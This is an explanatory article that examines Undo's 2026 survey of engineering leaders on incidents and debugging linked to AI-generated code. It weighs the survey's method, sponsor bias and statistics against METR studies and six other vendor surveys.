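# The 2026 Undo survey on AI-generated code, debugging and software failures

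## Who ran the survey, and what did it find?

In October 2026 Undo, a British company that sells debugging software, published a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large companies in the United States and the United Kingdom. The research firm Coleman Parkes, commissioned by Undo, asked them how work had gone since their teams began using AI to write code. Of the leaders, 81% reported that in the previous six months their organization had suffered a live-system failure that they connected with AI coding tools, and 79% reported that their teams released software no faster than before AI.

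The trade press put the result more strongly. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) also said such code creates a "comprehension gap" between the code a team runs and the code its engineers understand. The detailed figures come from *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The article includes comments from Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer.

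### The vocabulary of software failure

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human direction. Earlier AI assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a person typed. InfoQ says the survey is about agents, but Stokel-Walker's phrase for the 81% figure, "AI-coding tools", covers both kinds.

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and correcting it, and finding the cause can take far longer than fixing it. For example, a coding agent at a trading firm might rewrite the routine that rounds prices and introduce a defect that affects only one rare type of order. If the firm's tests include no orders of that type, the defect will reach production, the live system that customers or staff depend on. Engineers call a defect like this, which testing should have caught, a test escape.

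A week later the rare order arrives. The system rejects it, other orders pile up behind it, and trading stops. The firm now has a production incident, a fault in the live system serious enough to need a response. Incidents range from a feature that misbehaves for an hour to a full outage. The staff can see the stalled queue, but that is only a symptom. The root cause, the original fault that set off the failure, is in the rounding routine, perhaps many thousands of lines away from the code that handles the queue. If an engineer only restarts the queue, the same failure will happen when the next such order arrives.

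Engineering managers track these problems with a few standard measures. The change failure rate is the share of changes released to production that cause a failure needing repair. If the trading firm releases 50 changes in a month and four of them cause failures, its rate is 8%. Mean time to resolution is the average time from the start or detection of a failure to its repair. If those four failures took one, one, two and 20 hours to repair, the mean is six hours, mostly because of the 20-hour repair.

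### Undo and what it sells

Undo was founded in 2005, according to SiliconANGLE's *Undo lands $37M to give AI agents the runtime context* (2026). Its founders, Greg Law and Julian Smith, began by working evenings and weekends in Law's garden shed, according to Undo's *About us* page, and received seed funding in 2012. Undo is headquartered in Cambridge, and Law is its chief executive.

Undo's core product records everything a program does as it runs, so that an engineer can replay the run and inspect it forwards and backwards, a technique called time travel debugging. SiliconANGLE explains that most debugging tools show an engineer the code, whereas Undo's recordings capture what the code did. The product suits intermittent faults that nobody can reproduce on demand. Undo sells versions for C, C++, Go and Rust programs and for Java and Kotlin programs, and aims them at networking and telecoms,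 semiconductors, data management, financial services and specialised computational software.

Most of the customers Undo names are large technology companies with old and intricate code. They include the chip designer AMD, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the financial-data company Bloomberg, the business-software company SAP, the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Cadence, Siemens EDA and Synopsys, which make chip-design software. Undo promotes its product with published case studies, including one in which Palo Alto Networks resolves a long-standing firewall defect in 15 minutes and another in which AMD cuts debugging time from days to hours.

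On 15 June 2026 the company announced $37 million in new funding, partly to get its recordings into the tools that engineers use to fix AI-written code. Nine days later Undo (2026) announced Undo AI, which it called the most significant release in its history. The product lets coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, search the recordings for root causes on their own. Once an engineer has connected an agent to Undo's server, the agent chooses when to make a recording and which of Undo's tools to use on it.

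According to the press release for that launch, a coding agent normally has access to a program's source code, its documentation and perhaps its logs, the text records a program writes as it runs. It lacks the runtime context, the information about what the program did when it failed, so it makes a plausible guess that is frequently wrong. Law's summary was that "AI agents don't have an intelligence problem, they have a context problem." Law argued that a better model would not fix this, because a model can reason only about the information it has. Law also said that somebody has to answer for the code in critical systems, and "you can't be accountable for something you don't understand."

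Law also made an economic claim, saying that the product "makes Sonnet work like Opus". Sonnet and Opus are both lines of models from the AI company Anthropic, and Sonnet is cheaper and less capable. This improvement would let customers get more out of the AI they already pay for.

Coleman Parkes began surveying engineering leaders in July, weeks after that launch. Several of the answers Undo later published closely match the June argument. Law had said that agents hallucinate the causes of bugs, and 93% of the leaders reported a wrong diagnosis that came from a hallucination. Law had also worried about code that nobody understands, and the leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before their teams fully understand it. Undo had a product to sell when it commissioned the research, and the findings describe the need that product is meant to meet. That doesn't make the figures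 false. Undo has spent two decades on hard bugs in large systems, so it might well have noticed a real problem early and built a product for it.

Undo has since used what appear to be the findings in its marketing. By December 2026 its home page, *Automate root cause analysis with AI*, advertised root cause analysis 100 times faster and a new research report called "Overcoming the limitations of coding agents in complex software systems". In a November opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, *Why coding agents aren't delivering the promised gains for engineering*, Law (2026) argued that AI writes code in minutes while engineers struggle to understand and fix it.

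Undo also offers a briefing paper, *Bring Runtime Context to Your Coding Agent*, which Undo says contains "data from 300 engineering leaders" on why AI stalls on complex code, followed by a business case for getting more from spending on AI. Undo does not name the survey there or date the paper, but it is very probably the same survey, because the number, the kind of respondent and the subject all match. The timing also fits. In mid-August, during the months of fieldwork, Undo was still promoting a different paper, *Runtime Context to Make Coding Agents Work with Complex Code*, and its description of that paper mentions no survey of leaders. The 300 leaders in the briefing paper should therefore not count as a second group whose answers support the survey's findings.

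### How Coleman Parkes carried it out

Coleman Parkes surveys businesspeople for corporate clients. The blogger goncalovelosa reports in *AI Writes 42% of Your Code. Why Haven't You Shipped 42% Faster?* that it also surveyed 700 engineering practitioners in five countries for a 2026 report by Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software.

InfoQ calls the firm that collected the answers independent, and it was in one important respect, since its staff did not work for Undo and had no debugging software to sell. But Undo commissioned the survey and published the results, so the survey itself was not independent of Undo.

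The survey ran in July and August 2026. Its 300 respondents were senior engineering leaders, who manage the people who write and repair code. All worked at large US or UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. A codebase is all the source code behind a product, and mission-critical software is software an organization needs to do its main work. Undo's examples of such software are trading platforms and networking infrastructure, where a small mistake can do far more damage than a failed test.

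The sample covers a narrow slice of the software industry and resembles Undo's customer list. It leaves out small firms, as well as young products with little old code, where one might expect coding agents to work best. The leaders' experience is therefore a much better guide to large companies with demanding systems than to a start-up building its first app.

Stokel-Walker does not give the wording of the questions or explain how Coleman Parkes found its respondents. The wording matters for several of the figures, because a leader might say that AI code had "contributed to" an incident but not that it had "caused" it.

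### The findings

These are the results as Stokel-Walker reports them. They do not all count the same thing.

| Result | What the leaders reported | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | At least one production incident or outage in six months that they linked to AI coding tools | Leaders, each answering for an organization |
| More than nine in ten | Serious defects, poorly optimized code or test escapes in production | Leaders |
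| 93% | A wrong diagnosis of a root cause, brought about by an AI hallucination | Leaders |
| 79% | Release cycles no faster than before AI | Leaders |
| 16.9 hours against 9.8 | Time their engineers spend debugging and producing code | Average hours per engineer per week |
| 35% | AI-generated code that goes live before the team fully understands it | Share of code |

If all 300 leaders answered the question, 81% comes to 243 of them. They reported only whether an incident had happened, so a company with one brief incident between January and July counts the same as a company with 30 outages. The figure also doesn't account for how many changes each company released in that time, so it is not a change failure rate, although InfoQ's headline refers to failure rates. It includes incidents that fell well short of an outage. LeadDev wrote that four in five organizations had had outages "as a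 result of AI code", which omits the lesser incidents and turns a link that the leaders perceived into a cause.

The result on defects covers an even wider range of problems. Poorly optimized code gives the right answer but runs slowly or uses more computing power than it should. That is a nuisance and an expense but usually not an emergency, whereas a serious defect in a trading system could be one. Stokel-Walker's sentence joins these two problems and test escapes with an "or", so it could mean that more than nine in ten leaders had met each problem or that they had met at least one. On the second reading, the total would include a leader whose only complaint was a slow database query. All three problems were common in large software systems long before AI, so a figure above 90% is not surprising on either reading.

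The 93% figure is instead about AI used to debug code, whether an agent or a person wrote that code. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model produces as fluently as a true one, in this case about why something had broken. The finding shows that teams at these companies use AI to look for root causes, and that nearly all of them have seen it get one wrong at least once. It doesn't measure how often the AI was right. Human engineers also misdiagnose bugs, so a fair comparison would need both error rates.

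The leaders reported that an average engineer spends 16.9 hours a week on debugging and 9.8 on producing code. Debugging therefore takes up about 63% of the combined 26.7 hours. In a 40-hour week, the two tasks would leave about 13 hours for meetings, design and everything else.

Those decimals suggest more precision than the method can give. The respondents are managers estimating how other people spend their weeks, and an average of 300 estimates will come out to a decimal place however rough each one was. It is also unclear what the managers counted as debugging. Williamson says that engineers spend most of the time they save on writing code in three ways: reviewing what the AI produced, fixing it, and getting to know the codebase. Only the fixing is debugging in the strict sense, but a manager might easily count all three, and the 16.9 hours would then cover all the work done on code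 after an agent has written it. The hours reflect how the leaders think work is divided now, but Stokel-Walker gives no matching figure from before AI, so they can't show how much that has changed.

Stokel-Walker says debugging takes so many hours largely because 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. This explanation is reasonable, since code nobody understands should be slower to repair, but it is a guess that connects two separate results.

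To arrive at the 35% figure, a leader has to estimate how much of the team's live code came from AI and how much of that the team understood on the day of release, and few companies keep records of either. "Fully" understanding code is also a high standard. In the old enterprise systems that these companies run, years of assumptions and hidden dependencies have built up without anyone writing them down, and Stokel-Walker notes that often only experienced engineers know how it all fits together. A good deal of human-written code would not be fully understood either.

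Williamson argues that AI removes the usual way engineers acquired that knowledge, which was by writing the software themselves. When an agent produces a large part of an application in seconds, the engineer who has to maintain it may never understand it in as much detail as an author would have. Williamson calls such a tool a "code machine gun" because it produces huge quantities of software without increasing the team's ability to check and maintain it.

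Of the leaders surveyed, 79% said their release cycles, the time a team takes to get from one version of its software to the next, are no faster. That figure includes both teams that stayed level and teams that slowed down, and Stokel-Walker does not separate them. At most 21% reported faster releases. This is a poor return on a technology that companies buy mainly for speed, and probably the most awkward result in the survey for anyone selling coding agents. Williamson's explanation is that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to debugging it. Code is now very quick to write, but AI still gets requirements wrong and misses unusual cases, so bugs also arrive faster and pile up at the stage where people have to find and remove them.

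### The advice Undo draws

Undo recommends that companies stop judging AI by how much code it produces. It argues that defect rates and mean time to resolution give a better idea of whether AI is speeding up the delivery of working software.

Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity. An agent can write a thousand lines where a careful engineer would have written a hundred, which counts as a tenfold gain but gives the team more to review, more to test and more places to look when something breaks. A manager who tracks only the amount of code written will see a large gain, while customers see the same release dates as before. Williamson said AI has done a lot for the early part of the pipeline, but "the output end of the pipeline, not so much."

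Undo has an obvious interest in the advice to track mean time to resolution, because its products are supposed to reduce that number and a company that starts to watch it closely is more likely to become a customer. The advice is still sensible, but both measures can mislead. The number of defects can rise even if the defect rate stays the same. If the trading firm from earlier doubles its output to 100 changes a month and its change failure rate stays at 8%, the same engineers have to deal with eight failures a month instead of four. Mean time to resolution can improve just because many trivial faults, each fixed in ten minutes, pull down the average and hide the one that took a week. A team would want to see the counts next to the rates, and it would need the same numbers from the months before it adopted AI.

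The published figures in Stokel-Walker's account of the survey include no defect rate or time to resolution, for AI-written code or any other kind. The leaders surveyed reported whether incidents had happened and how their engineers divided their hours.

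## Does the survey show that AI increased debugging and failures?

According to InfoQ's headline, AI-generated code increases debugging and failure rates. Testing that claim requires measurements from before and after a company's engineers began using AI, but Coleman Parkes questioned the leaders only once, in the summer of 2026. Of the results Stokel-Walker reports, only the one about release cycles includes a comparison with the time before AI. The figures of 16.9 hours of debugging a week and 81% of companies having an incident are for 2026 alone.

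InfoQ words its article's one-line summary more carefully than the headline, stating that coding agents have sped up the writing of code and shifted the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. A bottleneck can shift without anyone debugging for longer. Suppose an engineer spends 16.9 hours a week writing code and 16.9 debugging it, and an AI tool then cuts the writing to 9.8 hours. Debugging rises from 50% of the combined time to 63%, the share the survey implies, but the engineer still spends 16.9 hours on it.

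### Debugging before coding agents

The 50% in that example comes from research done for Undo. In autumn 2012, Undo asked five MBA students at Cambridge to work out what bugs cost software companies. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge MBAs find software bugs that costs the industry $316 billion* (2013), the students found that developers spent half of their programming time finding and fixing bugs. They put the worldwide cost at $312 billion a year, although the figure in the headline is $316 billion.

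Undo worked with another Cambridge MBA project in 2020, this time on automated tests. Undo's *What is the actual cost of software failures?* reports that developers spent 26% of their time reproducing and fixing failing tests, and needed 13 hours on average to find and fix one failure from their backlog. Among respondents, 83% could not keep all their tests passing, and 41% said reproducing the bug was the biggest obstacle to fixing it faster.

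These numbers measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 2013 figure is a share of programming time, which presumably leaves out meetings and other work away from the code. The 2020 figure is a share of all the developers' time but covers only failing tests, so it may leave out bugs that customers find in the live system. The 2026 figure is in hours, and managers estimated it for their staff.

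Whether debugging seems to have grown depends on how the figures are converted. The 16.9 hours are 63% of the time engineers now spend producing and debugging code, which is more than the 50% of 2013, but they are only 42% of a 40-hour week. The 2020 figure was about a quarter of working time, or 10.4 hours of a 40-hour week, so 16.9 hours looks like a rise of more than 60%. But some or all of that difference could be debugging unrelated to failing tests, which engineers were already doing in 2020 but which that year's figure didn't include.

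The 13 hours per failure can't be compared with the 16.9 hours per week either, because one is the effort one bug takes and the other is a week's total. But the 13-hour figure is the closest thing in Undo's older research to a time to resolution, and repeating the question in 2026 would have given a real before-and-after comparison.

Undo's own evidence from the older studies shows that debugging took up a great deal of engineers' time long before coding agents existed. An estimate of 16.9 hours would not have been surprising in 2013, so the figure on its own doesn't show that AI made debugging worse. AI may still have added to the time spent, but the three figures are too different to tell.

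*On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (Beller, Spruit and colleagues, 2018) measured debugging directly and found a much lower number, but for a much narrower activity. It used a plugin in 458 developers' code editors to time their use of the built-in debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that a developer can look inside it. The developers spent less than 14% of their time in the debugger and did not open it at all in 91% of sessions. That figure leaves out other ways of debugging. In an accompanying questionnaire, about 72% of 176 developers said that they also examined log files, and about as many said that they added print statements, extra lines that make a program display what it is doing. Debugging might therefore take anywhere from a seventh to half of the week, depending on which activities are counted.

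### From 81% of companies to a failure rate

The 81% figure is the share of companies that had at least one incident, not the change failure rate. That share can be very high even when the change failure rate is very low.

Suppose that AI-linked incidents happen independently of one another and at the same average rate in every company. The number of incidents per company then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of scattered events. In that model the chance that a company has no incident is e^(−m), where m is the mean number of incidents per company. If 81% of companies had at least one, 19% had none:

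e^(−m) = 0.19, so m = −ln(0.19) ≈ 1.66

The average company would have had 1.66 incidents in six months. About 32% of companies would have had one, 26% two, and 23% three or more.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of changes, which Stokel-Walker does not report. Suppose each company released 10,000 AI-assisted changes in the six months, roughly what 400 engineers would produce at one a week each. An average of 1.66 incidents per company would then be a failure rate of about 0.017%, or one incident for every 6,000 changes. With only 1,000 changes per company, the rate would be about 0.17%.

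The headline number also depends on the length of the period it covers, which in Undo's survey was six months. With the same incidents at the same companies, the model gives a prevalence of about 24% for one month and 96% for a full year.

The share of companies that have an incident also rises when companies release more software, just as the trading firm in the earlier example had twice as many failures after doubling its output. If 81% of companies have an incident in the six months after such a doubling, and the failure rate per release hasn't changed, the model gives 56% for the six months before it.

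This model ignores differences between companies, which surely exist and would raise the mean number of incidents for the same share of companies affected. If half the companies averaged one incident and the other half averaged ten, about 82% would have at least one, almost the same as in the survey, but the mean would be 5.5 instead of 1.66. Incidents also come in clusters, for example when one bad release breaks several services in a week, and that too would push the mean above 1.66. However, leaders may have blamed AI for incidents it had no part in, which would make the true number lower. The 0.017% is not a finding, because it depends on the assumed 10,000 changes. The calculation establishes only that the survey's 81% is compatible with code that very rarely fails, as well as with code that fails often.

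### What a link to AI can mean

The leaders reported incidents "linked to" their organization's use of AI coding tools, a phrase that covers several different situations. An agent may have written the faulty line, or an engineer may have written it and relied on an AI-written test that missed the problem. The original fault may have had nothing to do with AI, but an engineer followed an AI's wrong diagnosis and prolonged a short outage. A leader could also link an incident to AI more loosely, reasoning that AI had led the team to release too much code too quickly.

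Even in the clearest of these cases, a fault in code that an agent wrote, AI may not have added to the total number of incidents, because a person would otherwise have written that code and might also have made a mistake. Suppose that AI writes 40% of a company's code and that its changes are as likely to cause an incident as those its engineers write. If the company has three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one comes from AI-written code is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Most leaders at such companies could truthfully report an AI-linked incident even if AI had not changed the number of incidents.

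The more code AI writes, the more failures will involve it, even if AI-written code is no more likely to fail. A fair test would compare AI-written changes with human-written changes of similar size and difficulty, or compare all of a company's incidents before and after it adopted AI, but the 81% figure comes from neither comparison.

Leaders can also miss a link between AI-generated code and an incident. If nobody recorded that an agent wrote a piece of code, the engineers who trace an outage to it may never know. The true share of companies with an AI-linked incident could therefore be higher or lower than 81%.

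### The sample and the sponsor

A margin of error reflects how much a result could vary by chance from one random sample to another. For 81% of 300 answers, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 300), or about 4.4 percentage points. If Coleman Parkes had chosen its 300 leaders at random from all leaders at such companies, the true figure would probably be between 77% and 85%.

That is precise enough for any conclusion from the survey, and a larger sample would not have helped much. But the formula covers only random sampling error. It assumes that every leader was equally likely to take part, and people who have just been through an AI-related outage may well be more willing to answer questions about one. If they were twice as likely to take part as other leaders, the survey would show 81% when the true figure was 68%. That error of 13 points is about three times the margin, and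 it would be the same size with 3,000 respondents.

The survey covered large companies with complex, mission-critical software, which would probably have many incidents in any six months, with or without AI. This makes the missing baseline a more serious problem, because their totals may have been high before AI too. Still, failures in these systems do the most harm, so it was reasonable for Undo to ask about them.

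Sponsors of surveys usually help to choose the questions, which can decide much of the result in advance. Wherever people do a lot of work, many will say yes if asked whether something bad has happened at least once, as with the 93% who had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis. Coleman Parkes could also have asked the leaders whether AI had ever found a root cause faster than their engineers would have. Most would probably have said yes, and a company selling coding agents could have used that result in its advertising. Stokel-Walker reports no result of that kind.

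Undo's earlier research also reached conclusions that favored its products. In 2013, the students reported that respondents who used Undo's technology spent 26% less time debugging, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, and Undo ended its account of the 2020 project by recommending time travel debugging. The 2013 comparison is weak evidence that the technology saves time, because developers who choose a special debugging tool may differ from other developers in skill or in the kind of bugs they face. Because Undo's research so regularly favors its own software, readers should expect the benefits of AI to get less attention.

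### How well people judge AI's effect on their work

The hours reported in the survey may also be unreliable, because people can be badly wrong about how AI affects the time their work takes. The best evidence for this comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI.

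Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) later restated the result. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. These skilled developers were judging their own work shortly after doing it, while the leaders in Undo's survey were estimating other people's work.

The METR trial is weak evidence about how AI affects speed today, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker. It is still useful evidence about how well people judge AI's effects, but it doesn't show that the leaders exaggerated AI's problems. METR's developers judged AI too favourably, and if the leaders did too, the problems would be worse than they reported. The 16.9-hour estimate could be far off, and nobody knows in which direction.

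To update its result, METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they considered its data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

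Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. It had also become harder to time tasks, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

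The raw results weakly suggest a speed-up. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates of the speed-up were too low, but called its data only very weak evidence of the size of the change. METR no longer regards the 19% slowdown as a current estimate of AI's effect on programmers.

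METR has since tried other methods, each with its own problem. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The report treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people give agents the tasks that suit them, including some they would otherwise never have done.

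In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and two times. For March 2025, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown at about that time. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial involved different people and value is not the same as speed. METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so even a careful survey can be far from a random sample.

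The latest estimate comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone in this pilot had AI, so the figure compares the two models and doesn't measure how much faster people work with either one than without AI. The pilot does avoid the problem that spoiled the second experiment, because nobody had to give up AI to take part.

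None of these studies counted failures in live systems. METR's task times include the debugging developers did before finishing a task, but not time spent on later outages. An engineer could finish tasks faster with AI and still cause more incidents, so a finding that AI speeds up coding doesn't contradict Undo's survey.

### What the leaders were in a position to know

METR's work also offers some support for Undo's survey method. After its own survey, METR recommended asking managers about their employees' gains from AI, because managers might give more grounded and less biased answers than the people doing the work. Managers see what a whole team delivers and have to decide whether the spending on AI is worthwhile, so they are well placed to answer some of Undo's questions but not others.

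The senior engineering leaders surveyed probably can't accurately report how many hours an engineer spends debugging in a week, which few companies record. They are better placed to judge release cycles, because releases have dates and customers waiting for them, and leaders hear about it when those dates are missed. In the survey, 79% said their cycles are no faster than before AI. Some may remember the earlier pace wrongly, and other changes at the company may have offset a gain from AI. Even so, the result is strong evidence that most leaders at these companies have not seen the faster releases they might have hoped for.

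Serious incidents are also hard for a leader to overlook. It is much less certain that AI was to blame, but AI-linked incidents would still be common in the sample even if many leaders were wrong about that. If a third of the 243 leaders who reported an AI-linked incident were wrong about AI's part in it, 162 would remain, or 54% of the sample. These incidents are common enough to justify a bank or network operator preparing for them.

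The result on wrong diagnoses depends even less on precise recall, because a leader has to remember only one case. It is good evidence that engineers at these companies should check an AI's explanation of a failure before acting on it, whatever the error rate is.

An increase is harder to establish. Researchers can ask survey respondents directly about change. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey that did this, in which respondents reported that production incidents had climbed over the past year. Following the same companies from before they adopt AI until well afterwards gives stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this for coding and code review at 718 firms, using the firms' different adoption dates to separate AI's effects from other changes over time.

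## Do other surveys agree?

Since about the start of 2025, six other companies that sell tools to software teams have published surveys about AI-written code, and most of their results resemble Undo's. CloudBees, whose products help companies build and release software, found that 81% of its respondents had production failures tied to AI-generated code, the same as Undo's headline number (Digital IT News, *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees*).

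The match with Undo's 81% is a coincidence, since the figures come from different surveys. The research agency TrendCandy questioned 213 technology leaders for CloudBees, while Coleman Parkes questioned 300 engineering leaders for Undo. Digital IT News also describes CloudBees' figure in two ways. Further down the same article, the 81% are leaders who had seen an increase in production issues attributable to AI-generated code. A company with two such issues last year and two this year fits the first description but not the second, so only the second would be evidence that things got worse. The article does not print the survey question, so it is safer to assume the first, weaker claim.

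### The six surveys side by side

Lightrun sells tools for inspecting software while it runs. It had Global Surveyz poll site reliability engineers, who keep live systems working, and leaders of DevOps teams, which build and run software. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* that the main result was that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production.

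*AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents to New Relic's survey saw more incidents once AI-generated code went live, although 94% rated such code above human-written code at review. New Relic sells observability software, which collects logs, timings and other signals from live systems so staff can see what is going wrong.

Qodo, which sells AI code review, hired the research firm Censuswide to survey engineers and their managers. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* gives the main result in its title. ITPro's *AI coding tools aren’t the solution to the unfolding 'developer crisis’* covers a Harness survey of 500 people about AI coding tools, which is separate from the one Coleman Parkes ran for Harness in 2026. Sonar sells SonarQube, a program that checks code for faults.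 Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) includes the survey questions, which the accounts of the other five surveys do not.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightrun | 200 reliability and DevOps leaders at large companies in the US, UK and EU | Published April 2026 | How much AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production | 43% of the code | Knowles |
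| New Relic | 200 US managers and executives who can buy software | Published June 2026 | Whether incidents rose once AI-generated code went live | 78% of respondents said they had | Tarre |
| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 3–6 March 2026 | Whether the organization had had an AI-related production incident | 89% of organizations had | Qodo |
| CloudBees | 213 enterprise technology leaders | 2026 | Production failures tied to AI-generated code, or an increase in them | 81% of respondents | Digital IT News |
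| Harness | 500 engineering leaders and practitioners | Probably early 2025 | Whether developers spend more time debugging AI-generated code | 67% of developers said they do | ITPro |
| Sonar | 1,149 developers worldwide | October 2025 | Whether AI-generated code takes more effort to review than colleagues' code | 38% said more, 27% said less | Sonar |

New Relic's survey comes closest to repeating Undo's. Tarre reports that 82% of its respondents had at least one production failure linked to AI-generated code in the previous six months. Undo's figure, which covers the same length of time and similar respondents, differs by one point, so Coleman Parkes's sample probably wasn't unusual. Qodo's 89% has no time limit, so it isn't directly comparable.

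The estimates of working time are close too. Lightrun's respondents put debugging, verification and troubleshooting at 38% of a developer's week, according to Knowles. That is about 15 hours of a 40-hour week, compared with 16.9 hours for debugging alone in Undo's survey.

New Relic also asked leaders whether incidents had increased, and 78% reported a rise of any size. None of Undo's published results covers this, so the 78% is more direct evidence of a change than anything in Undo's survey, though it depends on the leaders' memories. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) presents the figure under the heading "78% more incidents", which wrongly suggests that the number of incidents rose by 78%. Some of the reported rise may come from more code rather than a higher failure rate, since 67% of leaders in CloudBees' survey reported a significant increase in the amount of code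 over 12 months.

The Harness result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer who had no AI-written code to debug two years ago will spend more time debugging it now, whether or not total debugging time has grown.

Lightrun's 43% is hard to take literally. Knowles gives it as a share of code, while Lightrun's chief executive, Ilan Peleg, speaks of "almost half of AI-generated changes". If a company released 1,000 such changes a month, its engineers would be debugging 430 of them in the live system, or about 20 every working day, and few companies could work like that. The respondents may have counted any check on a newly released change as debugging, or they may have guessed too high.

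### What each sponsor found missing

The six sponsors broadly agree that AI-written code brings extra work or risk. They disagree about what companies lack, and each names something close to what it sells.

Undo's survey and four others each reported findings that favor what the company sells or promotes. Lightrun, which sells tools for observing running software, found that 60% of leaders considered poor visibility into running software the main bottleneck in resolving incidents. New Relic found that 96% of leaders rated observability very or extremely important for AI-generated code. CloudBees found that 70% of respondents considered maintaining tests a bigger burden than writing code, and it used the survey to introduce an index of how ready companies are for AI. Harness, which sells a delivery platform, found that 59% of developers had problems with deployments at least half the time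 when using AI tools. Undo sells tools that record running programs, and the leaders it surveyed reported AI misdiagnosing failures.

Qodo argues from its data that automated gates, which block code that breaks a company's rules, prevent outages. Among organizations with more than 10,000 employees, 68% had such gates and 40% had suffered a complete outage that they blamed on AI-generated code. Among those with 2,501 to 5,000 employees, 84% had gates and 27% had suffered such an outage.

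But the largest organizations employ at least twice as many people and presumably run more systems that can fail. Under the Poisson model used earlier for Undo's figure, the two shares correspond to these averages:

−ln(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.51 outages per organization

−ln(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.31 outages per organization

The largest organizations would then have had about 1.6 times as many outages as the smaller ones, with at least twice as many employees. They may have had fewer outages per employee, despite having fewer gates. These figures are therefore not evidence that gates prevent outages, though they might well do so.

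Sonar makes a similar comparison. It reports that SonarQube users see larger benefits from AI in code quality, defects and the cost of rework than other developers do, and suggests that systematic checking is the reason. But teams that pay for a checking tool may have been more careful to begin with.

All these products could be useful, and several of the companies probably know more about failures in live systems than most academics do. But someone who read only one of the surveys would get a different idea of what to buy depending on which one they read.

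### What agreement among them is worth

Several surveys are better than one when their errors are unrelated. A simple way to see this is to write each survey's result as a sum:

result = true figure + bias shared by all the surveys + error particular to this survey

If six surveys have errors that are specific to each survey and similar in size, averaging the results cuts the typical error from this source to 1/√6, or about 41%, of what it would be for a single survey, but does not reduce the bias the surveys share.

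These surveys probably share much of the same bias. Lightrun, New Relic and CloudBees, like Undo, questioned only leaders, mostly at large companies. All of New Relic's respondents could buy software, so they were also potential customers. Leaders who had just been through an AI-related outage may have been keener to take part in Undo's survey. If the same happened with New Relic and CloudBees, their figures would also be too high.

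Sponsors also choose which surveys to publicize. A company that sells protection against outages has little reason to promote a survey showing that outages are rare. The surveys that reach readers are therefore skewed toward bad news about AI-written code.

Sonar's survey shows how much the results depend on the question. Sonar asked developers how AI had affected their team's technical debt, the extra future work that comes from messy or hasty code. Given a list of harms, 88% picked at least one, most often code that looked correct but wasn't reliable. Developers also saw a list of benefits, and 93% picked at least one, most often better documentation. At least four in five developers therefore picked something from both lists. A company could truthfully publish only the first number and make AI look harmful, or only the second and make it look helpful.

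Sonar also reports results that fit Undo's account less well. Of the developers it surveyed, 70% said AI improved time to market, and 60% said it improved how often they release features or fixes. Most of the leaders Undo surveyed saw no faster releases. The two groups differ in role and in the kind of software they work on, and a developer may count a small fix as a release while a manager may think of the next version of a trading platform.

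AI had not obviously added to drudgery either. Developers in Sonar's survey spent 23% to 25% of their week on what the company calls toil, which includes debugging old code, and the share was nearly the same for frequent and infrequent users of AI. Among those who used AI several times a day, 25% named correcting AI-written code as one of their biggest sources of toil, compared with 15% of those who used it weekly or less. The frequent users were slightly less likely to name debugging old or poorly documented code, at 30% compared with 34%. This looks more like one kind of repair work replacing another than a large overall increase, although people who choose to use AI often may differ from the rest in other ways.

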